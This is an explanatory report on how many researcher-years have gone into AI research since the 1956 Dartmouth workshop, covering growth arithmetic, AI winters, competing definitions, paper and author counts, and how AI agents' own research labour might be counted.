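# How much research effort has gone into AI since 1956

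## Researcher-years and why anyone counts them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to get machines to do things that take intelligence when a person does them. The field was named in 1955 and held its first meeting, a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, in 1956. Since then, governments, universities and companies have paid a growing number of people to work on it. Nobody kept a count as the field grew, so there is no record of how many people worked on AI in any given year or how much work they did in total.

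The surviving counts of AI researchers are partial and differ widely. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a rough survey of the field's size, co-written by Sinick. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had a little over 1,000 members. A society for neural networks had a little over 2,000, and an electrical engineers' society for computational intelligence had about 7,000. Microsoft's index of academic papers listed about 260,000 authors under artificial intelligence, more than two hundred times the ACM group's membership. These figures could all be right, since many researchers never join a society and an index of authors can include people who wrote one paper as students and never published again.

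Everyone who estimates the total therefore starts from a proxy series, a yearly record of something else, such as papers or research budgets. They convert it to researcher-years using a factor such as the cost of employing one researcher for a year. A budget of 10 million dollars converts to 100 researcher-years if each costs 100,000 dollars, but only 50 if each costs 200,000.

### What the number is for

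Most of the interest in researcher-years comes from people trying to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Seventy years after Dartmouth, people still don't generally agree that any system meets that standard, and it is natural to treat the long wait as evidence that the problem is hard.

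How strong the argument "they have been trying since 1956" is depends on how many people were trying, and when. If a few thousand people had worked on AI in every one of those seventy years, another decade with the same number of people would add only a seventh to the work already done, and nobody would have much reason to expect it to go differently from the first seven. The argument is much weaker if a few dozen people worked on AI at first, a few thousand later, and most of the researchers arrived recently, because the next decade could then easily contain more work than all the earlier ones together.

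Sinick and his co-author argue that money, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years are all more relevant inputs to progress than calendar years. Davidson's forecast treats each stretch of work without AGI as a failed trial, and it gives different answers depending on whether trials are defined by researcher-years or calendar years. Counting research effort also has a more practical use. It can show whether a handful of funders or research groups account for most of the work, which would help anyone who wants the field to take its social consequences more seriously decide whom to talk to.

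A plain count of researcher-years gives a year of Marvin Minsky's time the same weight as a year of a beginning student's, and nobody has a good way to adjust for this difference in quality across seven decades. Researcher-years also measure effort, so they are a poor guide to what the field produced.

### The units

A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year. Two people who each spend half their time on research for a year also make one. Headcount is the number of people, whatever share of their time goes to research, while full-time equivalent (FTE) adjusts for that share. National statistical offices take their definition of FTE from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which divides the hours a person or group actually spent on research and development in a period, usually a calendar year, by the hours conventionally worked in that period. UNCTAD's *Employed in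 R&D in FTE*, a United Nations glossary entry, uses the same formula.

A professor who spends 40 percent of her working time on research and the rest on teaching therefore counts as 1 in a headcount and 0.4 in full-time equivalents. Nobody can count for more than 1, however long they work. The manual calls for both figures because each is misleading on its own. Leaving out everyone whose main job is something else makes the total too low, while counting them all as whole researchers makes it too high. The manual also classes doctoral students who do research as researchers, which adds a good many people in any university subject.

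Annual effort is the number of researcher-years done in one year. Cumulative effort is the sum of annual effort from 1956 to a given date.

The Dartmouth workshop shows how poorly a headcount can measure research effort. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a "2 month, 10 man study" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. By May 1956 John McCarthy, the mathematician who organised the workshop, was telling its funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, to expect 11 people. He later lost his attendance list. Grace Solomonoff pieced the summer together from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Ray Solomonoff's list has 20 people. A list that McCarthy sent round afterwards has 47, but it mixes participants with visitors and people who were only interested.

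The headcount for the field's founding event is 10, 11, 20 or 47, depending on the list. Only three people (McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff) stayed for all eight weeks, and the daily sessions drew between three and about eight. That attendance comes to 24 to 64 person-weeks, or between half and one and a quarter researcher-years, so the event amounted to roughly one researcher-year of work.

### Why most of the work is recent

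If a field grows steadily, there is a simple relation between its annual effort and its cumulative effort. Call this year's annual effort L and the continuous growth rate g. Then s years ago the annual effort was L × e^(−gs). Adding up all the past years, which means integrating that expression from s = 0 back without limit, gives

cumulative effort = L / g

A field that has 100 full-time researchers and has always grown at 10 percent a year (g = 0.1) has accumulated 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 researcher-years. That equals ten years of work at its present size, no matter how old the field is. Half of that work took place in the last seven years (the doubling time, ln 2 / g) and nine tenths in the last 23.

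Real fields begin at some point, of course. If the annual effort was L₀ at the start, the total since then is (L − L₀) / g. This falls short of L / g by the fixed amount L₀ / g, and the shortfall stops mattering once the field has grown a good deal. Here is what happens to an imaginary field that starts with 100 researchers in 1956 and grows at 10 percent for seventy years:

| Year | Annual effort | Cumulative effort | Share of the 2026 total |
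|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 272 | 1,718 | 0.2% |
| 1991 | 3,312 | 32,115 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 14,841 | 147,413 | 13% |
| 2016 | 40,343 | 402,429 | 37% |
| 2026 | 109,663 | 1,095,633 | 100% |

This field did 3 percent of its work to date in its first 35 years. If its growth continued, it would do as much work in the next seven years as in the previous seventy, whereas a field with a constant staff would need another seventy.

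The same arithmetic lies behind the old remark that most scientists who have ever lived are alive now. The historian Derek de Solla Price, whom Sinick and his co-author cite, found in 1961 that the number of scientists had doubled about every 15 years for centuries. At that rate the number doubles three times in 45 years, so seven eighths of all scientists up to then would have started within the previous 45 years, and most of them would still be alive.

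For AI, the formula is only a rough guide because the answer depends heavily on the growth rate, g. Davidson's sources gave estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers from 3 to 21 percent a year, and he settled on 11 percent, based on the growth in published papers. With 100 researchers today, 3 percent growth implies about 3,300 past researcher-years, while 21 percent implies fewer than 500.

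The estimate L / g is also wrong when the growth rate has recently changed. Soon after a field speeds up, it undercounts the work done in the slower decades before. In a slump, when g is close to zero, it gives a total that is far too large. AI has had both speedups and slumps, so the actual course of its growth matters to the estimate.

### Booms and winters

After Dartmouth, the work was concentrated in a few laboratories, mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In the 1960s they depended heavily on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Histories of the field usually describe two later "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and people often blame it on a hostile 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that reason with rules supplied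 by human specialists. That boom ended late in the decade, and the second winter is usually dated from 1987. Researchers turned increasingly to statistical methods that learn from data. The main approach today is deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. This period is conventionally dated from 2012, when such a network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

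A count of researcher-years depends on whether people left the field during the AI winters. Apparently few or none did in the first one, as the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). The ACM's AI interest group had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, well into the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

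Membership is a rough measure of effort, since a curious programmer could easily join an interest group, and the same years may well have been bad for the big ARPA-funded laboratories. Haigh thinks the story of an AI winter came from those laboratories, because they trained the people who later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Still, it would be odd for membership to almost triple while the number of working researchers fell substantially.

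The second winter is harder to dismiss. Haigh calls it the real one in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, but that figure tracks only the use of the phrase. The term "AI winter" became known through a 1984 panel, where the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which funding dried up and everybody hurriedly renamed their research projects. Something like that did happen. Work on neural networks continued as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", so a count that looks only for the words "artificial intelligence" will miss it.

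Publication counts suggest that the growth of AI research slowed after 1995 but did not collapse. Sinick and his co-author estimated from Microsoft's index that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50 percent every five years until 2010. As continuous rates, those are about 14 and 8 percent a year, so the 10 percent in the imaginary field above is plausible. Growth picked up again afterwards. *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research* (Jayabalasingham et al., 2019) counted about 60,000 AI publications a year by 2017, with growth of 12.9 percent a year over the preceding five years, compared with 2.3 percent for research as a whole. The number of papers each person writes can change, but it would have to change a lot for the number of researchers to have fallen while publications grew this fast.

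### Why the count starts in 1956

Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls the workshop, which the college hosted, the birth of the field. Forecasters follow the same convention. Davidson starts his main count at the end of 1956, though he considers other dates reasonable too. The best argument for the date is that the workshop's proposal stated the goal. McCarthy and colleagues based it on the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. If the count is meant to measure how much effort has gone into AGI, it makes sense to start when a group first announced that they were pursuing it.

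People had been working on the problem for years by then. The proposal credits "considerable theoretical and experimental work" on networks of artificial neurons to Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, among others, and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, was a common name in 1950 for work on thinking machines. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, spoke at Dartmouth about his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself until it reached a stable state. According to Grace Solomonoff, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics and its dominant personality, Norbert Wiener. Treating 1956 as the start of the field therefore partly reflects academic politics.

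The choice of start date matters more when counting calendar years than when counting researcher-years. Moving the start back to 1946 adds ten years to seventy, but in the imaginary field above it adds only about 630 researcher-years to a total of 1.1 million, or less than a tenth of one percent. That total depends far more on who counts as an AI researcher today than on whether Ashby and Wiener were doing AI, because almost two thirds of the field's researcher-years fall in its last decade.

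## What counts as AI research

In 2024, four people could all call their work AI research: someone trying to build a program that can learn any job, someone improving the general methods computers use to plan, a speech engineer training a recogniser for telephone calls, and a dentist running a ready-made image classifier over X-rays. A count that includes people like the engineer and the dentist is several times larger than one that excludes them.

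The usual definitions nest, so that each takes in everything in the one before it:

- General-intelligence work is research by people who are trying to build a machine with general ability.
- Core AI adds general methods for reasoning, search, planning and storing knowledge, whatever the researcher hopes they will lead to.
- Broad AI adds machine learning, computer vision, language, speech and robotics.
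- AI with its users adds people who apply these methods in other fields, such as medicine or astronomy.

At Dartmouth, general-intelligence work and core AI were nearly the same thing, because the organisers aimed at every feature of intelligence. The two diverged as researchers specialised. Researchers rarely state their ultimate hopes in their papers, so it is hard to tell who was still working on the original goal.

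### How databases decide

Most counts start from a database of papers and pick out the ones about AI by keyword, by subject category or with a trained classifier.

The simplest method is to search for keywords. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) searched 137 million peer-reviewed publications from 1960 to 2021 for 214 phrases compiled by the OECD. A publication counted as AI research if at least one phrase appeared in its title, abstract or keywords. About 3.1 million publications, or 2.3 percent, met this criterion.

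The result depends on the list of phrases, and experts' lists differ a good deal. When Hajkowicz and colleagues compared the OECD's 214 phrases with another research group's list, only 25 had an exact match and 113 had no match. The OECD published its list in 2020 and drew the phrases from papers that a database already classed as AI, so the list probably misses some early papers that used older terms. This may partly explain why the share of publications identified as AI in 1960 was only 0.02 percent.

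Databases usually assign subject categories by journal. The Lens, the database Hajkowicz and colleagues used, places each paper in one or more of 333 research fields according to the journal it appeared in. This method is quick and consistent, but it counts a paper on neural networks in a physics journal as physics.

A trained classifier learns from examples which texts belong together. It can recognise an AI paper that contains none of the expected phrases, but its results also depend on what its makers considered AI. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* uses a program that assigns papers to about 15,000 computer-science topics. The program looks for exact topic names in the title and abstract, then infers related topics from the way words are used. It then drops topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader areas above those that remain. The report counts about 102,000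 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024.

A third count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles published from 2017 to 2022, and the yearly number grew by 121 percent over that period. The count covers all fields but requires an English title or abstract, so it leaves out articles published only in Chinese. It also leaves out research that companies don't publish. In later figures for 2019 to 2024, ETO attributes 459,932 articles to China, or 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.8 million in all.

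If output grew smoothly between the published figures, the counts for 2021 would be about 200,000 papers in Stanford HAI's series, about 245,000 in ETO's, and about 470,000 in Hajkowicz and colleagues'. Part of the gap arises because Stanford HAI counts only computer science papers. The keyword search also includes any paper from any field that uses one of the phrases.

Counts for subfields can differ even more than the totals. ETO found about 185,000 robotics articles in the six years it covered, or about 31,000 a year, while Stanford HAI found only about 5,000 for 2024. Many roboticists publish in engineering journals, which may explain most of the difference.

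Figures also differ between editions of the AI Index because the compilers have changed their methods. An earlier edition, cited by Hajkowicz and colleagues, used the Scopus database and put AI at 3.8 percent of all publications in 2019. The compilers have used OpenAlex, an open catalogue, since 2025, and the 2026 edition puts AI at 40.9 percent of computer-science publications in 2024. Most of that jump comes from dividing by computer science instead of by all research. A proxy series that combined the editions would present changes of database as changes in the field.

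With those warnings, the four definitions have roughly these sizes:

| Definition | Rough size in papers |
|---|---|
| General-intelligence work | Unclear from papers; the ten companies that publish most wrote about 1.5% of AI articles in 2019–2024 (ETO) |
| Core AI | At most 64,000 in 2024 (Stanford HAI) |
| Broad AI | About 258,000 in 2024 (Stanford HAI), or about 300,000 a year in 2019–2024 (ETO) |
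| AI with its users | About 470,000 in 2021 (Hajkowicz and colleagues) |

The figure for core AI is the sum of the paper counts for Stanford HAI's topics of logic and reasoning, knowledge-based systems, multi-agent systems and evolutionary computation. It is an upper limit, because a paper with several topics may be counted more than once. Machine learning is a topic of about 196,000 papers, roughly three quarters of the total, so broad AI today is mostly machine learning.

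The figure for general-intelligence work is little better than a placeholder. Several of the ten companies have no particular interest in AGI, and those that pursue it publish only some of their work. Companies produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 but only 11.5 percent of the AI publications of 2024. A count of papers therefore largely misses the people most openly trying to build AGI.

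Counts of people have the same problem of definition. Stanford HAI also reports data from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI authors and inventors from their published output. Its 2025 figures for 21 countries, not including China, add up to about 523,000 people, 220,520 of them in the United States. This headcount is closest to AI with its users, since the specialities include healthcare, cryptography and chip hardware.

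### Users and developers

Hajkowicz and colleagues studied how AI spread through the sciences, so it made sense for them to include users of AI. In 1960, 48 of their 333 fields had at least one AI paper, and most of these were in computer science, engineering and decision science. More than half the fields had one by 1972, and over 98 percent have one now. In dentistry, AI's share of publications rose from 0.9 percent in 2020 to 1.7 percent in 2021.

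Research effort is hard to measure by counting papers, because a dentist's paper on training a standard network on X-rays counts the same as the paper that introduced the network. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that AI publishing grew by an average of 26 percent a year in the five years to 2021, compared with 17 percent in all the years before. They attribute part of the recent growth to free software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which lets researchers use AI methods without having to build them.

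Research that uses AI doesn't necessarily contribute much to AI, even when there is a lot of it. Hajkowicz and colleagues cite a review of 62 published studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers found that none of the models was fit for clinical use. In ETO's table of companies, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, published 1,834 AI articles from 2019 to 2024, more than Meta (1,746) or Nvidia (1,614). The utility's articles received about 10 citations each, compared with more than 100 for the other two companies' articles.

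Still, papers by users of AI haven't crowded out those by its developers. Hajkowicz and colleagues measured how unevenly AI papers are spread across the 333 fields with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every field has the same number and 1 if a single field has them all. The coefficient fell from 0.91 in 1960 to 0.72 in 1980 and has stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 since. Other fields took up AI, but computer scientists increased their AI publishing faster than researchers in any other field.

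### Which definition fits AGI

The argument for a narrow definition of AI research is that only work aimed at AGI can count as a failed attempt to build it. An engineer who set out to make better dictation software, and did, did not fail to build AGI. If Davidson's failed trials are supposed to show how hard AGI is, it seems wrong to include the engineer's years of work among them. Under the narrow definition, the long wait since 1956 is weak evidence that AGI is hard.

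Researchers' aims are a bad guide to what moved the field forward. The team that built the 2012 ImageNet winner wanted to label photographs, but their success also changed the direction of research on general systems. Stated aims also go in and out of fashion, as when researchers renamed their projects in the second AI winter.

The same reasoning could support the widest answer, which includes everyone who uses AI methods. Users find out where methods break and pay for better ones, and some invent methods themselves. But most users don't change the methods they use, and there are now so many users that the total would depend heavily on a small average contribution.

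AI research is better defined by what the work does. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. That is close to broad AI, which best fits the question of how much effort has gone toward AGI. Counting only general-intelligence work gives a sensible low estimate, and counting AI with its users gives a sensible high one. A forecaster has to use the same definition for the whole period, because a narrow count for the 1960s and a wide one for the 2020s would greatly exaggerate the growth.

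### Hard cases

Engineers did most of the work on pattern recognition in the 1960s. They wanted machines to read printed characters or pick out signals, and many of them would not have said they were doing AI. Their years of work still belong in the count because they were improving what machines could perceive. Leaving them out would also be inconsistent with modern counts, since Stanford HAI lists pattern recognition as a topic on 59,000 AI papers in 2024.

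Control theory is harder to classify. It deals with systems that correct themselves by feedback, such as an autopilot, and some of its mathematics later went into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But most control engineers were trying to keep aircraft and chemical plants stable. It is sensible to count only the work on machines that learn, though others would draw the line differently. The choice has little effect on a total to 2026, because so little of that total dates from the 1960s.

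Research on neural networks outside AI departments should count in full. The psychologist David Rumelhart helped to popularise backpropagation, the method that still trains most neural networks, and a count restricted to computer-science departments would miss him. Keyword searches find more of this work. In Hajkowicz and colleagues' table, AI made up 0.4 percent of psychology publications in 1980, the same share as in engineering. But some psychologists and neuroscientists used networks as models of the brain, with no interest in making machines more capable.

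Computer chess began as a test of machine intelligence, and its programmers developed general techniques for searching through possible moves, so the early work counts as core AI. By the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, much of the effort was going into special-purpose chips and knowledge of chess openings, and little of that carried over to anything else. A forecaster who counts only work that could have led to AGI might well exclude the later years. Broad AI includes them because playing chess is a capability. Few people worked on chess, so the decision hardly affects the total.

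Chip design matters much more. Better chips have made AI more capable, and Nvidia's engineers could fairly claim to have contributed more than most people who write AI papers. But they contributed computing power, which forecasters generally treat as a separate input. If researcher-years included chip designers, a model that also included computing power would count their work twice. It is cleaner to leave out chip designers unless they also do AI research. Zeki's data include chip designers, and in South Korea a fifth of the AI authors and inventors specialise in hardware and connected devices.

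Data labelling raises the same question for low-paid work. AI systems need people to sort photographs or grade a chatbot's answers, and there can be a great many of these workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats data as an input to a model's capabilities, separate from the computing power used to train it. On that view, labelling is a cost of the research, like electricity, though a researcher who works out what to label, and how, is doing research.

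Product engineers at a frontier lab are the hardest group to separate from researchers. An engineer who builds the billing page is not doing AI research, but one who gets a training run to work across thousands of chips is, by the CSET definition, even if she never writes a paper. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lab's total staff may not track its number of researchers, and they ask labs to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers. Until they do, anyone using a frontier lab's headcount has to guess what share of the staff does research.

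### Machine labour

Since early 2026, frontier labs have done a growing share of their work with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researcher-years measure only people's work, so they don't count what the agents do.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much its Claude models contribute to its AI research and development. Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, and Anthropic found no area where it had reached AL5.

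The company also reported that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000.

Anthropic's staff built this self-reported measure from internal records, including Slack messages, which outsiders can't check. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-made work carries risks.

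Even if the figures are right, there is no single way to convert them into researcher-years. If each agent counted as a person, 30,000 agents would supply 30,000 researcher-years in a year, because the statistical rules count nobody as more than one full-time equivalent. If hours were counted instead, 30,000 agents running for all 8,760 hours of a year would do as many hours as 146,000 people who each work 1,800. If only people count, the agents supply no researcher-years.

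The hours also differ in value. An agent may spend an hour on something that a good researcher would have known not to try. People still have to check the results, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic. Once review is the bottleneck, another thousand agents add much less than the previous thousand did.

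The 26 percent doesn't settle the matter either, because it is a share of the work, and cheap agents let a company take on work it would never have paid a person to do. A hundred researchers still supply a hundred researcher-years each year, even if their agents lead a quarter of an enlarged programme. It is therefore reasonable for a historical total to count only people and report machine labour separately. Machine labour barely affects the total from 1956 to 2025, but within a few years it could make researcher-years a poor measure of effort.

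Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists at several universities and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, offer a replacement. They combine three inputs to research: human researchers (L), experimental compute (E), which is the computing power used to try out ideas, and inference compute (K), which is the computing power used to run AI systems that do research. Research effort then grows at the average of the three growth rates, weighted by how much is spent on each:

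g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here g is again a continuous growth rate, and S is an input's share of research spending. Suppose a lab spends 30 percent of its research budget on people, 60 percent on experimental compute and 10 percent on inference. If these inputs grow at 20, 100 and 200 percent a year, research effort grows at 6 + 60 + 20 = 86 percent a year, whereas counting only researchers would give 20 percent.

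Inputs are weighted by spending because a lab trying to do its research at the lowest cost will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. An input's share of spending then shows how much the research depends on it. If people account for 30 percent of the budget, 1 percent more people yields about 0.3 percent more research effort. Labs may misjudge how much each input contributes, in which case the shares reflect only what the labs believe.

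Nobody outside the labs can yet calculate the formula properly. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes on inference. For a rough calculation, they assume that research effort triples each year, because frontier-lab staff and computing power both seem to have grown at about that rate. If those two inputs grow at the same rate, the split between them doesn't matter. Inference is growing much faster. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. If inference is still a small share of spending, as they think likely, leaving it out has little effect on the estimate for now.

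The formula also gives only a growth rate. Adding up effort since 1956 this way would require a starting level and a yearly record of how researchers divided their money between salaries and computers, so historical estimates are still based on headcounts.

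## Papers, authors and conference attendance

Paper counts are one of the longest proxy series for AI research. The 2014 study by Sinick and Luke Muehlhauser is still useful because its counts start in 1965. The counts come from Microsoft Academic Search, an index that sorted papers, authors and journals by discipline.

### AI as a share of computer science

Sinick and Muehlhauser mostly compared AI with computer science instead of relying on absolute numbers. An index that misses a third of AI papers probably misses a similar share of other computer science papers, so the ratio between them is largely unaffected. Sinick and Muehlhauser made most comparisons twice, once for "artificial intelligence" alone and once with three related disciplines added: machine learning and pattern recognition, computer vision, and natural language and speech.

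| Measure | Computer science | AI | AI's share | Share with related disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2005–2010 | – | – | about 10% | about 20% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 | 8% | 13% |
| Top conferences | 3,519 | 361 | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 7,125 | 63% | 192% |
| Turing Awards, 1966–2012 | 46 | 6 | 13% | – |

They concluded that AI made up roughly 10 percent of computer science research. The 20 percent for papers in all four disciplines is closer to broad AI, though it counts some papers more than once. Each share stayed about constant across five-year periods back to 1990, so AI apparently grew about as fast as the rest of computer science until 2010.

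The organisations row looks implausible, and Sinick and Muehlhauser called it a puzzle and gave it little weight. This may be because a university with one AI paper counts as much as MIT, and because adding up four disciplines can count the same university four times.

The authors row is more informative about research effort. AI had 16 percent of computer science authors but only 10 percent of the papers. Unless AI papers had many more authors each, the average AI author had about 40 percent fewer AI papers than the average computer scientist had computer science papers. Many of the AI authors probably worked mainly on something else.

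The number of AI papers published each year grew by about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1995 and by about 8 percent a year from 1995 to 2010. At these rates, the field published more than 200 times as many papers in 2010 as in 1965.

Sinick and Muehlhauser didn't estimate how fast the number of AI researchers grew, because they hadn't looked into it deeply enough to do so meaningfully. As a "very weak proxy", they cited the number of researchers in all fields in OECD countries, which grew 3.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2005. Over 15 years, the number of researchers would grow 1.6-fold at that rate, while the number of AI papers grew 3.4-fold. They also cited research suggesting that the average researcher was becoming less productive, partly because papers had more co-authors. If AI followed that trend, the number of AI researchers grew faster than the number of AI papers.

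### Growth in later databases

Microsoft has since closed the index, so anyone extending the series has to switch to another database. Stanford HAI's paper counts imply growth of about 9 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, although the increase in 2024 was only 6.3 percent. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives counts from Digital Science's Dimensions database of just under 10,000 AI papers in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024, or growth of about 8 percent a year.

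These two series agree on growth while disagreeing more than fourfold on the number of papers in 2024. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in the *2021 AI Index Report*, an earlier edition of Stanford HAI's report, found much less agreement when they put several databases side by side:

| Series | Period | Growth | Per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, Microsoft Academic Search | 1965–1995 | at least 64-fold | 15% or more | Sinick |
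| AI papers, Microsoft Academic Search | 1995–2010 | 3.4-fold | 8% | Sinick |
| Peer-reviewed papers, Scopus | 2000–2019 | nearly 12-fold | 14% | *2021 AI Index Report* |
| Journal papers, Microsoft Academic Graph | 2000–2020 | 5.4-fold | 9% | *2021 AI Index Report* |
| Conference papers, Microsoft Academic Graph | 2010–2019 | 1.09-fold | 1% | *2021 AI Index Report* |
| Preprints on arXiv | 2015–2020 | 6.3-fold | 45% | *2021 AI Index Report* |
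| AI papers, Dimensions | 2000–2024 | 6-fold | 8% | Ellis |
| AI papers in computer science, OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 2.5-fold | 9% | Stanford HAI |

The highest and lowest rates are poor estimates of growth in the number of researchers. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and much of its 45 percent growth probably came from existing researchers starting to use it. The 1 percent growth in conference papers covers the decade in which deep learning became the dominant approach, and it is hard to believe that the number of people working on AI barely changed in that time. Growth of 8 to 14 percent a year fits most of the other series, and the 11 percent that Davidson chose is in the middle of that range.

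The gap between Scopus and the Microsoft series partly reflects what each database covers. Coverage also changes over time. The *2021 AI Index Report* warns that its Scopus figures came from an entirely new selection of publications and can't be compared with those in earlier editions. Sinick and Muehlhauser quote a 2008 comparison of databases which found that Scopus then covered only articles published after 1995, so it could not have shown the field's early growth.

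Counts also depend on which languages they cover. CSET deliberately included CNKI, a large Chinese-language database, in *Counting AI Research*, and notes that its results may therefore differ from counts that leave it out.

The growth rates can still show when the work took place, even if nobody knows how many researcher-years go into a paper. The Microsoft rates up to 2010, followed by Stanford HAI's rate up to 2024, give this distribution:

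| Period | Share of all AI papers to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 6% |
| 1995–2010 | 23% |
| 2010–2024 | 71% |

With the faster Scopus rate after 2010, the last period's share rises to 79 percent. These are also the shares of research effort if the average paper took the same amount of work throughout.

The slower version implies a total of about 3 million papers to 2024, or about eleven and a half years of output at the 2024 rate of 258,000 a year. The ratio is similar over a shorter period in Scopus, where *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research* found just over 600,000 AI papers from 1998 to 2017, or ten years of output at the 2017 rate.

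### Counts of authors

A few recent reports count authors as well as papers. In 2025, an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and Dongbi Data, a technology firm in Shenzhen, published an analysis of 96,961 AI papers from 2015 to 2024. *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* (Peng) reports that the analysis covered nearly 200,000 researchers and drew its papers from leading journals and conferences. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) gives national figures of over 63,000 researchers in the United States and 52,000 in China.

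China's figure was below 10,000 in 2015, so it grew by at least 20 percent a year. The figures may be running totals of everyone who had published since the start of the period, rather than counts of those active in each year. A running total would keep rising even if the number of active researchers stayed the same, because it still includes people who have left. If the figures count only those active in each year, they are a rare direct measurement of growth in the number of researchers.

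Digital Science has a lower figure for China. Ellis gives it as 30,000 active AI researchers plus a "massive student and postdoctoral population". Researchers in China wrote about 29 percent of the 2024 papers whose country Stanford HAI could identify. If the rest of the world has as many researchers per paper as China, there are about 100,000 active AI researchers worldwide. A count under the Frascati rules would be higher because it would include doctoral students who do research.

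Zeki counted about 523,000 people, excluding China. The UNIDO and Dongbi analysis has a far lower figure, 200,000, largely because it started from selective journals and conferences. Neither figure is adjusted for the share of time people spend on research.

Counting only prestigious publications also makes a series erratic. The number of papers in the UNIDO and Dongbi analysis fell by 18 percent from 2015 to 2016, and by 13 percent from 2023 to 2024. It is very unlikely that the number of working AI researchers fell that sharply in 2016. Zhang presents the 2024 fall as a turn towards more targeted innovation. But ICCV, a big computer-vision conference, meets only in odd years, which accounts for part of both falls if the analysis includes its papers.

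Sinick and Muehlhauser cite the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted 26,700 jobs for computer and information research scientists in the country. If 10 to 20 percent of those jobs were in AI, the US had about 2,700 to 5,300 AI researchers. But this figure leaves out most university researchers, because the Bureau counts professors as teachers and most doctoral students don't appear in this occupation either.

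### From papers to researcher-years

To turn papers into researcher-years, one needs to know how many authors the average paper has (k) and how many papers a full-time researcher puts their name to in a year (n). For P papers published in a year:

researcher-years = P × k / n

If the average paper has four authors and each full-time researcher co-authors two papers a year, a paper represents two researcher-years. If each co-authors eight, it represents half a researcher-year. The number of papers per researcher-year is the number of papers each researcher co-authors a year divided by the average number of authors per paper.

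Neither number is known for the whole field, but the UNIDO and Dongbi data suggest a range. About 97,000 papers had about 200,000 different authors, or about two per paper. Many were students who appeared once, and most of the others also did work that isn't in the data. If the average person spent between three months and two years of full-time work on these papers over the ten years, each paper took between about half a researcher-year and four researcher-years.

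Applied to 2024, these factors give the following:

| Database | Papers in 2024 | At 0.5 researcher-years each | At 4 researcher-years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 60,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| OpenAlex | 258,000 | 129,000 | 1,032,000 |

The highest estimate is 34 times the lowest. The work assumed per paper accounts for a factor of eight, and the choice of database accounts for the rest.

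Both extremes look wrong. The lowest is 30,000 researcher-years for the whole world, but Digital Science found that many active researchers in China alone. The highest is over a million, but Zeki's headcount would be only about 740,000 even if it were raised to allow for China's share of papers, and it includes users of AI, chip designers and people who do research part-time.

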